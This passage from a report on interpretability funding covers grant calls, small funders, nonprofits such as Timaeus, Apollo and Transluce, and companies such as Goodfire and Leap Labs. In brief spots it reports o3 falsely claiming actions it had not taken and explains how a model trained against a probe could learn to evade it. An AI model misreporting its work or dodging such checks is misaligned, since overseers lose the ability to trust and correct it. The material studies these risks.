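The lab proposes to charge a fixed amount for each active feature, however strong it is. The quantity to minimize becomes

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[f > 0]$$

where the last term is $\lambda$ if the feature is active and zero otherwise. The SAE now reports the correct strength whenever $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$, and reports zero for anything weaker. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 1, while one of strength 0.4 disappears. In a first version of the proposal, the lab plans to show that the new SAE reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active features.

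Open Philanthropy could consider this version under its topic on feature representations. The lab would have to name the limitation it was addressing, and it could easily cite reconstruction errors, which are on Open Philanthropy's list and are partly caused by underestimated features. But the project is a small change to an existing method, and many researchers in the area were already making small changes, so Open Philanthropy would probably choose a more original proposal. Schmidt Sciences would exclude the project because its request explicitly rules out this kind of work.

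Now suppose the lab adds a test for lies. It trains SAEs with the old and new formulas on the same layer of a model, then trains a probe on each one's features to tell lies from honest answers, using labeled examples. It tests both probes on a kind of lie not in the training data. For comparison, it also trains a probe directly on the activations and asks another language model to judge the answers from the text alone. This version fits Schmidt Sciences' program and could compete under Open Philanthropy's starred topic on applications.

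The funders might interpret the same results differently. Suppose the new SAE detects more lies than the old one, but the judge that reads only the text outperforms both. The project would have met Open Philanthropy's condition by making the comparison, and it could then test whether the judge and the probe work better together. It would have missed Schmidt Sciences' main goal. But both funders had to decide before there were any results, so a good experimental plan would have mattered more than a prediction of success.

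The choice would also depend on how much money the lab needed. If it needed only $60,000 for computing, it could ask Open Philanthropy for that amount, whereas Schmidt Sciences' minimum was $300,000. An established nonprofit could also seek general support from Open Philanthropy, which would let it carry out the first version of the project without defending that particular plan in its application.

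### What the calls produced

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a total for the 2025 call, though it sometimes reports such figures. Klemin (2025) reported in a newsletter that its call on effective giving (donations to charity) led to 11 grants worth more than $1.5 million. For technical safety, the public figures cover whole programs. By November 2025, the technical safety team expected to grant more than $130 million that year, over three times as much as in 2024. If the call cost the planned $40 million, it would account for about 31 percent of the year's grants and 44 percent of the increase. No public source shows whether it cost that much or considerably more.

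Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. These figures are larger because they include security and the training of new researchers. They do not separate interpretability from other subjects, or grants made through the request for proposals from other grants.

Few individual awards can be traced to the call by name. Good Ventures lists $1,100,000 for Redwood Research to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call, but doesn't give the projects' topics. Granted AI reproduces a September 2025 university notice of two more grants, to the computer scientist Huan Sun, for research on the risk that AI systems become misaligned. These records are not enough to calculate how much of the call's funding went to interpretability.

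Good Ventures sometimes states in the database which call a grant came from. For example, *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* attributes a two-year grant of $1,922,145 to the separate call on capability evaluations. The record of Christopher Potts's interpretability gift lists no call. The gift might have come from an application under the 2025 call, or Open Philanthropy might have approached him. Other awards from that spring and summer, including those to Jacob Steinhardt and Emma Pierson at Berkeley, also fit the call's timing, but a date alone doesn't show where a proposal came from.

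The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 226 public AI safety grants by the foundation in 2025. Sorting them by subject would show roughly how much went to interpretability. It would show how much of that came through the call only if every record listed the grant's source.

The records also do not show whether starred topics received more money. To find out, we would need the number of applications and the awards for each topic, because the stars were partly an instruction about where to apply. If a starred topic received 100 proposals and an unmarked one received 20, Open Philanthropy could treat both equally, funding a tenth of the proposals in each, and still make five times as many grants in the starred topic because the star had attracted more applicants.

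Open Philanthropy's preference about new organizations changed, at least publicly. In 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it wrote that it was more active in helping to start organizations and had approved $160 million for a new one, Resolution, to work on alignment. It still described staff time as the main limit on its work. A shortage of evaluators had also slowed its replies in 2025 and may partly explain why the call set a higher bar for new groups, which took more time to check.

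Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to the interpretability pilot of its decisions in the summer of 2026. It is unclear how many awards it made or who received them. Any project that started that summer would have had at most a few months to produce results by October.

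## Nonprofit groups and their funding histories

Most of the new interpretability nonprofits started before Open Philanthropy opened its 2025 call. Timaeus and Neuronpedia began with grants small enough for a few individuals to make. EleutherAI's interpretability team and the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group each received a grant for work led by one named researcher. Apollo Research and Transluce began on a larger scale, and both have since put more of their effort into evaluations.

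### How the small funders decide

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations, and its managers decide who gets them. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, it accepted about 19 percent of applications between May 2023 and March 2024 and paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants, an average of about $38,000. When the managers disagree about an application, they vote. They lean toward funding a project if one manager is very excited about it and the others are neutral, because they expect a few unusual successes to account for much of the fund's impact.

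The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for some of the early research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years and also supported Hoagy Cunningham. Both worked on a 2023 paper that used SAEs to find interpretable directions in language models. But the stated purpose of Smith's stipend was to build language-model tools to help alignment researchers with feedback and writing. He switched to SAEs while LTFF paid his living costs, and LTFF doesn't seem to have chosen the subject for him.

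Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, considered the 2023 SAE research by independent researchers and Anthropic among the year's most meaningful advances in interpretability. A senior figure in AI safety who read a draft of this assessment strongly disagreed about the independent researchers, arguing that only Anthropic had produced enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it.

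An applicant's chances of getting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also depended on when they applied. The fund raised its bar several times up to about September 2023 as its money ran short, then lowered it after new donations and matching money from Open Philanthropy came in.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more formal method. For each round it recruits several recommenders, who read the applications and state how valuable the first dollar to each organization would be and how quickly that value falls as the organization gets more. Software then allocates each recommender's budget, a little at a time, to whichever organization that recommender values most at that point. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to group A at 10, falling steadily to zero at $400,000, and the first dollar to group B at 5, falling steadily to zero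 at $200,000. Group A gets $250,000 and group B gets $50,000, because at those amounts she values another dollar to either group at 3.75. As at LTFF, strong support from one person can be enough to get an organization funded, though SFF's donors decide how much weight to give each recommender and have the final say.

Manifund, the regranting website, publishes its regrantors' reasons for their grants. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Manifund's staff approve every grant, but they allow conflicts of interest if the regrantor discloses them. Decisions are spread among the regrantors, but a single donor paid for the first round, as Manifund said at the time.

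Interpretability has lately been a small part of the program. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors spent $2.0 million. Grants with titles clearly about interpretability or its software came to about $35,000, and Transluce received another $40,000. Neel Nanda, a regrantor who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave his largest grant, $200,000, to Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI. He may have thought that interpretability groups could find money elsewhere, or that Forethought was a better use of it.

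### Timaeus

Timaeus set out to study how a network's internal structure forms during training, an approach its founders call developmental interpretability. It relies on singular learning theory, in which a solution to a task has to balance accuracy against complexity. After $n$ training examples, the theory favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

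Here $L$ is the average error per example, and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. A solution with a low $\lambda$ keeps working under larger disturbances to its weights. If a complicated solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one and a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher, the complicated solution is favored once $0.01n$ exceeds $10 \log n$, at about 9,100 examples. The founders wanted to detect such switches, called phase transitions, and eventually to use them to notice dangerous capabilities as they form.

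In 2023 the founders of Timaeus asked Manifund's regrantors to fund a six-month test of their research idea, which drew on an unfamiliar branch of statistics. They said in their proposal that they had no other funding. When they announced Timaeus that October, it had $142,000, mostly through four regrantors. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had supervised Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, in the MATS training program and was also an adviser to the new group. An institution would probably have wanted an expert opinion on the statistics before funding the work, but Hubinger already knew Hoogland.

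Timaeus had low operating costs. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, received its grants, so the founders could start work before setting up a charity. By early 2024 the team had six people and enough money to last until October. Timaeus admitted that it was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and would lose good researchers if this continued. A year later it was offering salaries of $70,000 to $140,000, still below Conjecture's median of roughly $150,000.

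Timaeus then received more small grants, and by mid-2024 it had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund thinks that public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. If so, their endorsement may have been worth as much to Timaeus as the $142,000.

Timaeus asked for another $670,000 in its proposal *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* and received $80,680, about 12 percent. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who supported the request, praised the team for working well together and producing a lot in a short time. He had not evaluated the research in depth, and he was somewhat skeptical because other elegant theories of neural networks had turned out to explain little. If this one failed too, he expected the team to notice and find another direction. He also disclosed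 that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked in FAR AI's shared office. Open Philanthropy awarded Timaeus $1.6 million the following winter, when the group was about to run out of money.

By then, Timaeus and its collaborators had found that small language models develop in distinct stages, though not necessarily sudden ones. The team had begun calling these "developmental stages", a term from biology, instead of "phase transitions", and had then become more interested in practical safety problems. The $670,000 would have paid for four projects, including a backdoor detector and a study of jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behavior.

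Timaeus never built the detector or did the jailbreak study as planned. With most of the money missing, it went straight to the evaluations project, a partnership with UK AISI that aimed to use the learning coefficient to distinguish a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that had learned the underlying skill. Timaeus did not publish that project, although some of the ideas went into a later paper that UK AISI funded. Hoogland attributes the change of plan to both the shortfall and new possibilities in other research. Timaeus attempted less because it lacked money, but it kept the same theory.

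In 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to form a new nonprofit, first named Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and now called Resolution. Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, about a hundred times Timaeus's largest earlier grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The foundation confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

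Timaeus's research is only one part of the new organization, Resolution, which also plans to work on game theory and on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders argued that one large organization would find it easier to raise money and could spread the cost of security over many projects. But its only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, whereas Timaeus had drawn on at least six sources and could have survived a rejection from any one of them.

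### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia as a game in which players would work out what individual neurons respond to, so that volunteers could label more of a network than researchers had time for. In July 2023 it received $2,500 from two Manifund regrantors, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch. *Regranting in 2026* identifies this as its first funding. Later that year Neuronpedia was near the end of a three-month grant, and Lin was paying for servers himself. He asked for donations and said he was also open to selling shares.

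The same two regrantors had given $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been doing interpretability research on his own for six months. Lin and Bloom had separate grants but began to collaborate. They turned the game into a reference site for researchers who use SAEs, as described in Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers could upload an SAE, search its features, test them on new text, and send colleagues links to interesting ones.

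According to *Regranting in 2026*, Bloom used his grant to release SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and to work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for DeepMind's open-weight models. He now leads research on model transparency at UK AISI. Neuronpedia has kept running since he moved to government. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced that anyone could copy and run the code, and released four terabytes of data with it.

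These grants, which totaled $27,500, probably brought the best return of any small grants in the field, though Manifund chose the example to promote regranting. They paid for time and server space. Lin changed agenda because of working with a researcher who needed the tool, which many others were also starting to need in 2023. If SAEs had not caught on that year, the same money might have produced a website with few visitors.

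Shared tools still received little funding after they became popular. In the summer of 2025, three regrantors gave $18,000 in bridge funding to TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use to read and change activations. Nanda gave about $7,000 toward SAELens and related projects. These amounts would cover only weeks of a software engineer's salary.

### Two grants tied to one researcher

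EleutherAI began as an online community of volunteers who trained and released language models, and it later added interpretability research. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) once declined to fund the organization because its work looked mostly like research on making models more capable, but was interested in funding alignment research by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy similarly tied its four-year, $2.6 million grant to Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, and the people she hired to assist her.

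Belrose's team at EleutherAI had already worked on the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's provisional answer at each layer. Cunningham and Smith's SAE paper also grew partly out of EleutherAI's online community, which provided computing power, and three of the five authors chose to list EleutherAI as their affiliation. Open Philanthropy's staff already liked this research when they spent about an hour discussing past and future work with Belrose and EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman.

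The grant didn't confine the team to one method. In 2024 Gleave noticed that the team had begun its own research on how networks develop during training, and he gave Timaeus some of the credit. Timaeus, which had $142,000 of startup money, had therefore influenced a group with $2.6 million by publishing results that other people found interesting.

Open Philanthropy gave Atticus Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group $737,000 over two years, starting in September 2024. There is no sign that the grant changed the agenda Geiger had brought from Stanford. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger divided the field's possible benefits into predicting, controlling and understanding models. The grant period ended around September 2026, and it is unclear whether the group has found replacement funding.

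A grant for a named researcher protects a team's funding if the organization's priorities change. EleutherAI's leaders could not spend Belrose's grant on training another language model, even if they came to think that was more important. The four-year term also gives the researcher enough time to abandon a method that isn't working and still have something to report.

A team that depends on one researcher may not survive if she loses interest in the job. If she leaves, the funder may let the money follow her, approve a successor or end the grant, and her staff have to wait for the decision. If a team leader has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that she stays for all four years is $0.85^4$, or about 52 percent. If three people could each lead the team and decided independently whether to leave, the chance of losing all three within four years would be about 11 percent.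 Colleagues often leave together, which would make that chance higher.

### Apollo Research

Apollo was founded in 2023 to detect deception in AI systems, using interpretability and behavioral tests. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.5 million to get started and another $2.2 million in general support in May 2024. Manifund lists Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among its past grantees.

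Apollo published both interpretability research and work on deception and evaluations from early on. The dated list in GreaterWrong's *Apollo Research (org)* includes a post on strategic deception from September 2023, a beginner's guide to evaluations from January 2024 and a new way of training sparse autoencoders from May 2024. Apollo's interpretability team was substantial. AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* credits one Apollo paper to Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel, Dan Braun, Stefan Heimersheim and several others.

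In January 2025 these four and Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, published a different approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Sharkey was well known for his early research on SAEs, but he and his colleagues had noticed conceptual and, later, practical problems with them. The new method breaks up a network's weights, which perform the computations, instead of its activations.

It starts by writing all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta$, and looks for components $P_c$ that add up to it:

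$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

Many sets of components would satisfy this, so the method also requires that the network need only a few of them for any one input and that each be simple. In each training step, the researchers run an input through the whole network and estimate how much each component affected the output. They then run the input again using only the most influential components, and adjust those until the output matches the original. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, for example, responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output.

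The simplicity condition is necessary because a single component containing the entire network would satisfy the other two conditions and explain nothing. Sharkey told Daniel Filan in an interview that the team was not fully happy with this measure of simplicity. He was also unsure whether a network has one true decomposition or whether researchers are just looking for the shortest useful description.

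The researchers did not stay at Apollo. In *41*, a June 3, 2025 episode of his podcast, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, his team at Goodfire works on parameter decomposition. On June 27, he, Braun and Bushnaq published an improved version of the method. Sharkey's own page, *Lee Sharkey*, links to a further paper on Goodfire's website, from May 2026, on the weights of language models. Mendel became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, whose 2025 call, issued a month after the Apollo paper came out, suggested decomposing weights.

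Apollo's decision to concentrate on evaluations is harder to date. The description of its May 2024 grant already listed capability evaluations first. Sharkey, who led the parameter-decomposition research, left between January and June 2025, and the AI Safety Fund's grant later that year was for black-box monitoring. Apollo probably shifted gradually, over about a year.

The available evidence doesn't show why. Evaluations were attracting far more money than interpretability in 2024, and investors could offer Sharkey's team resources that a nonprofit would have struggled to match. But general support didn't require Apollo to change, and the researchers had their new method before they left. Sharkey's agenda depended less on the kind of organization he worked for than on having an employer. He had worked on SAEs at Conjecture, a company, before helping to found Apollo, a nonprofit, and he then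 took parameter decomposition to Goodfire, another company.

### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched Transluce in October 2024 to build tools for understanding AI systems. In their launch letter, they argued that AI companies could not be the main judges of their own products' safety because of their commercial interests. They said outside experts therefore needed tools they could inspect and improve, and that an independent nonprofit could release these tools to everyone. The founders planned to test the tools publicly on open-weight models before working with AI companies and governments.

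The first tools used AI systems to study other AI systems. One described what each neuron in a model responded to, and users could browse the descriptions and switch neurons off. One user asked Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and it answered zero. The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user switched them off, the model correctly answered two. This was one person's experiment on one prompt, but it shows the kind of investigation the founders wanted to make easy.

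Transluce's *Our Purpose* lists Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that backs new AI safety organizations, among its early supporters but does not give amounts. Schmidt Sciences had already supported Steinhardt through an AI2050 fellowship.

Around the end of 2025, Transluce was trying to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. It earned about 20 percent of its funding from customers and hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. Donations would support it until then, and would later fund public work that customers would not pay for. Transluce planned to spend 60 percent of the new money on expanding its existing research, including ten times as much computing. Another 15 percent was for evaluating new models and urgent risks, 10 percent for governance, 10 percent for new research topics and 5 percent for overhead.

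Four Manifund regrantors gave Transluce $10,000 each in March 2026, or 2 percent of its target there. One of them, Nanda, praised Transluce for identifying important problems early. He and another of the four, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, worked for companies that had used Transluce's software. Their praise may still be sincere, but an organization that checks AI companies has to be careful about whose money and approval it relies on.

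By then, Transluce's staff included researchers from Google DeepMind, former startup founders and a head of governance, Conrad Stosz, who had led AI policy work in the US government. Interpretability was one of five groups of achievements that Transluce listed. The others were a platform for analyzing what AI agents do, methods for provoking unexpected behavior, tests of particular models, and standards for outside evaluators. More than 25 organizations used the platform, Docent. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't.

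Evaluation and oversight had become Transluce's main purpose, and the group later described itself in those terms in a job notice. But it continued its interpretability work, training models to describe the meaning of their own activations in words and looking for small circuits of neurons that explain a behavior. Nanda particularly liked its argument that researchers could find circuits using ordinary neurons, without transcoders. Transluce had never committed to SAEs, so it had no need to abandon them.

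Limited access to model weights probably encouraged the shift. A reader of the launch letter asked how the tools could work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights outsiders did not have. Only the tools for studying behavior could, so customers who want to check the most widely used models have more use for an evaluation platform than for a neuron browser. Still, the founders had included tools for studying behavior from the beginning and had always intended to work with companies and governments. The 20 percent of funding from customers may have sped up a change they had already planned.

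### The groups compared

These histories can establish the order of events. For example, Timaeus chose its theory more than a year before Open Philanthropy funded the group, so it did not choose the theory to fit that grant's terms. The histories can also show when researchers took an agenda with them to a new organization, as happened with parameter decomposition. They can't show how likely a new group is to survive, because all six groups lasted long enough to leave a public record.

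Groups that closed quietly are missing from this record. A researcher who spent a $30,000 stipend on an idea that failed, then took a job elsewhere, might appear in a list of grants but would have no launch announcement or annual update. If funders supported 30 such attempts and six became lasting organizations, a collection of case histories would contain only those six. Small grants would then look like a reliable way to start an interpretability group, even though four out of five had not produced a lasting one. The groups also wrote much of this record themselves, often while asking for money.

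| Group | Founding aim | First known money | Later money | Change of agenda | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Explain how structure forms during training | $142,000 through Manifund, 2023 | $800,000 in all by mid-2024; about $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy; UK AISI | Toward safety applications | Part of Resolution |
| Neuronpedia | A game for labeling neurons | $2,500 through Manifund, 2023 | A three-month grant; other amounts unclear | Became a research platform for SAEs | Open-source tool |
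| EleutherAI's interpretability team | Interpret language models, within a larger nonprofit | Computing and volunteers | $2,642,273 from Open Philanthropy, c. 2023 | Added research on training | Grant due to last until about 2027 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Research, teaching and mentoring | $737,000 from Open Philanthropy, 2024 | None known | None apparent | Two-year grant over; renewal unclear |
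| Apollo Research | Detect deception, partly through interpretability | $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy; AI Safety Fund | Toward evaluations and monitoring | Active; parameter decomposition continues at Goodfire |
| Transluce | Open tools for understanding AI | Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, amounts unknown | Customers; $40,000 from Manifund regrantors | Toward evaluation and oversight | Active |

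## Venture-backed companies

Lee Sharkey and several colleagues left Apollo for Goodfire, a San Francisco company that has raised $207 million from investors since 2024. Leap Labs, a much smaller company, began with $425,000 in grants. Both companies set out to fund interpretability research by selling tools based on it, and both have since sought customers among scientists.

### Goodfire's investors

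Eric Ho and Dan Balsam worked together at a recruiting startup before founding Goodfire with Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. They made Goodfire a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Usually only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it does little to protect that purpose if they care mainly about profit.

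Goodfire has sold shares in three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Eric Schmidt, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed |

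Menlo and B Capital each owned shares in Goodfire before leading a round. They knew the company well, but they also stood to gain on paper from a higher share price. The rounds they led are therefore weaker evidence of Goodfire's value than rounds led by new investors would have been.

Menlo Ventures made its seed investment in Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic to invest in AI startups. According to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Goodfire was the first company from the fund to raise a full Series A, and Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board. Anthropic bought shares directly in that round, its first direct investment in another company.

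Anthropic directly invested only $1 million in Goodfire's Series A, or 2 percent of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report relaying The Information. Anthropic's approval probably helped Goodfire more than the money. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

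The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought 12 percent of the company. Eric Schmidt invested his own money in the round, though the amount is not public. His foundation rarely funds this kind of organization.

### From debugging tools to designing models

At the seed stage, Goodfire planned to sell tools that would let developers see why a model misbehaved and correct it without retraining. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared this to brain surgery. The company intended to use the $7M to hire engineers and researchers and improve its technology.

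Four months later, Goodfire introduced a platform called Ember. A developer could enter a prompt, see which parts of the model were active, and switch off the ones responsible for a wrong answer. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) explains that developers could also describe a change in ordinary words. If a developer asked for puns in every reply, Ember would find the relevant components and adjust them. Adjusting a model's components in this way is called steering, and Goodfire had demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 3 with sparse autoencoders in September 2024.

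Goodfire also released some of its SAEs for free. In January 2025 it published SAEs for two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, and in April it added two for DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. By its Series A, Goodfire had done most of what it had promised at the seed stage.

Goodfire planned to use the $50 million to expand its research, develop Ember with customers, and study image, reasoning and scientific models. It published a tool for editing images through a model's internal concepts that May and an improved form of parameter decomposition in late June. It then announced partnerships with Radical AI on materials science and with the Mayo Clinic on genomics. Menlo listed Sharkey as a member of Goodfire's team when it announced the Series A, so he had moved by mid-April.

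By its Series B, Goodfire aimed to help design models as well as debug finished ones. It described its platform as a "model design environment" for examining what a model has learned, changing its behavior, and monitoring it in use. Goodfire said it was putting more effort into training, and reported halving a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by using interpretability during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers.

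This use of interpretability has a known danger. If training penalizes a model whenever a probe detects hallucinations from its activations, the model could learn to make the same errors with activations the probe doesn't recognize, instead of learning to be more accurate. It would then look better but be harder to check. Developers need a separate test of accuracy, not used in training, to tell which has happened.

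Goodfire's other stated aim was scientific discovery. It studied a model that Prima Mente, a biology company, had trained on epigenetic data (records of chemical marks that affect which genes are active), and reported finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. In this kind of work, researchers interpret a model to find new knowledge about the world, even if nobody is worried about the model's behavior.

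The Series B announcement doesn't mention Ember, and it is unclear whether the new platform replaced Ember or grew out of it. Goodfire kept the basic aim of editing models from the inside, but its intended users changed more. Ember was open to any developer who could write a prompt, whereas in 2026 Goodfire was looking for "a few select design partners" and planned to work closely with each.

### Goodfire's customers and revenue

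Goodfire has named several partners, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research institute that developed the DNA model Evo 2. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, credits Goodfire's tools with finding new biological concepts in Evo 2. Goodfire doesn't say in its announcements whether each partner pays full price, pays a little, or only shares data and credit.

The clearest everyday use is at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, which detects personal data in several languages. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes a talk in which Goodfire's Mark Bissell used this as an example. Bissell contrasted working directly on a model's internals with having a second language model judge each output, which is expensive. A probe can be much cheaper because it reads activations the first model has already computed.

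None of the three funding announcements gives a revenue figure. If investors had valued Goodfire at 25 times its annual revenue, a high multiple, that revenue would have been $50 million, and the company would probably have advertised it. The investors were more likely paying for the team and for what it might sell later. In May 2026 Goodfire announced that it had passed an outside audit of its security controls, which large corporate customers often require.

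In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's summary of the report, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

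In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for researchers from Goodfire, Apollo, Transluce and METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do) to examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behavior. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. It's unclear whether OpenAI is paying for the work.

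### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow, a machine learning researcher, asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for money to start Leap Labs, an interpretability organization. The LTFF awarded her $195,000 on April 14, 2023 (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, *Jessica Rumbelow*), about five times its average grant over the following year. Her plan included commercial applications to pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy gave another $230,000 for interpretability methods that work on any kind of model. Leap Labs became a business in keeping with its original plan, so the funders had reason to expect it.

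The founders of Leap Labs introduced the company on a forum in 2023, seeking investment as well as grants. They planned to build a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a model, ideally with its training data, and give an understandable explanation of what the model had learned. The engine would assume as little as possible about the model's design so that it would still work on the next generation of models.

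One reader thought Leap Labs was well worth funding for charitable reasons, but asked how it would make money. The founders expected to sell access to the engine and offer it free or at a discount to some researchers. They were also considering publishing the code and charging for a hosted version. Another question was whether the company should protect its mission by becoming a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Goodfire later took.

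Others worried that the company would help developers build more powerful AI. The founders accepted that anyone who understands a model better may also learn how to improve it, but they expected most improvements to be specific to one model. For example, if their engine showed that a model was biased because its training data lacked variety, the developer could fix that model without learning how to make all models more capable. They judged that the safety benefit outweighed this risk.

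The sharpest disagreement was about using interpretability for science, which the founders had called "an important side quest". A critic said this might be "safety washing", meaning ordinary AI research presented as safety work, and knew of hardly any useful scientific knowledge gained from interpreting neural networks. The founders replied with three published examples and said they were interested only in narrow systems trained for one field. The critic was not worried about those systems, but thought methods developed for them might be risky elsewhere.

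That side project is now Leap Labs' main business. The company offers an automated "Discovery Engine" that takes a table of data, trains neural networks on it and reports the patterns they find. A seed company, for example, might supply years of data on soil, weather and crop yields. If a network learned that one variety fails only when a dry spring follows a mild winter, the engine would try to extract that rule and test it statistically. In a pitch published by The AI Conference, the company named agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets and described agriculture as a route into pharmaceuticals.

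Leap Labs is still small, with between one and ten employees according to Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, a page on a company-data site, reports that it has raised $3.0 million, without confirmation from the company. If that is correct, Leap Labs has raised about seven times as much as it received from the two grants, but less than 2 percent of Goodfire's total.

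The company still uses interpretability, but now mostly to explain data, while its charitable funders had hoped for tools that explain AI systems. It isn't clear whether customers, investors or early research results caused the change. Scientific customers have one practical advantage over AI companies. A crop seed company can hand over all its data, while a company such as OpenAI seldom gives outsiders access to its model weights.

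### How the rounds compare with the grants

Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds of $7 million, $50 million and $150 million. Open Philanthropy's listed awards wholly for interpretability came to $8.1 million, or $16.5 million including awards partly for interpretability. Because Goodfire's third round, the Series B, took place in 2026, the table also compares the grants with the first two rounds alone.

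| Goodfire's rounds | Amount | Ratio to awards wholly for interpretability | Ratio to all awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and Series A | $57 million | 7 | 3.5 |
| All three | $207 million | 26 | 13 |

These ratios overstate the difference in research, partly because the two kinds of money pay for different staff. If each Goodfire employee costs $500,000 a year, including computing and other expenses, the three rounds would pay for 414 person-years. At $90,000 a year for a doctoral student, $8.1 million would pay for 90 student-years. Goodfire's funding is 26 times as large but would buy less than five times as much labor. A student is usually less experienced than a Goodfire researcher, but a company also has to employ salespeople, lawyers and engineers who maintain the product.

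A grant also often covers a set period, such as the two years that Good Ventures lists for Atticus Geiger's group, while the $50 million from Goodfire's Series A had no end date. Spending it all before the Series B ten months later would have taken $5 million a month, enough for about 120 employees at the same rate. Goodfire probably still had much of the money when it raised more, so its funding total is a poor measure of how much research it did in 2025.

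A grant also leaves ownership unchanged, whereas Goodfire gave up perhaps 12 percent of the company in its Series B. A university whose research fails can apply for a grant for something else, but a company that fails to grow may attract new investors only at a lower share price, or not at all.

A university shares the cost of research that a grant supports, whereas Goodfire's investors have to cover all of the company's costs until revenue from customers does.

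### What investors can offer

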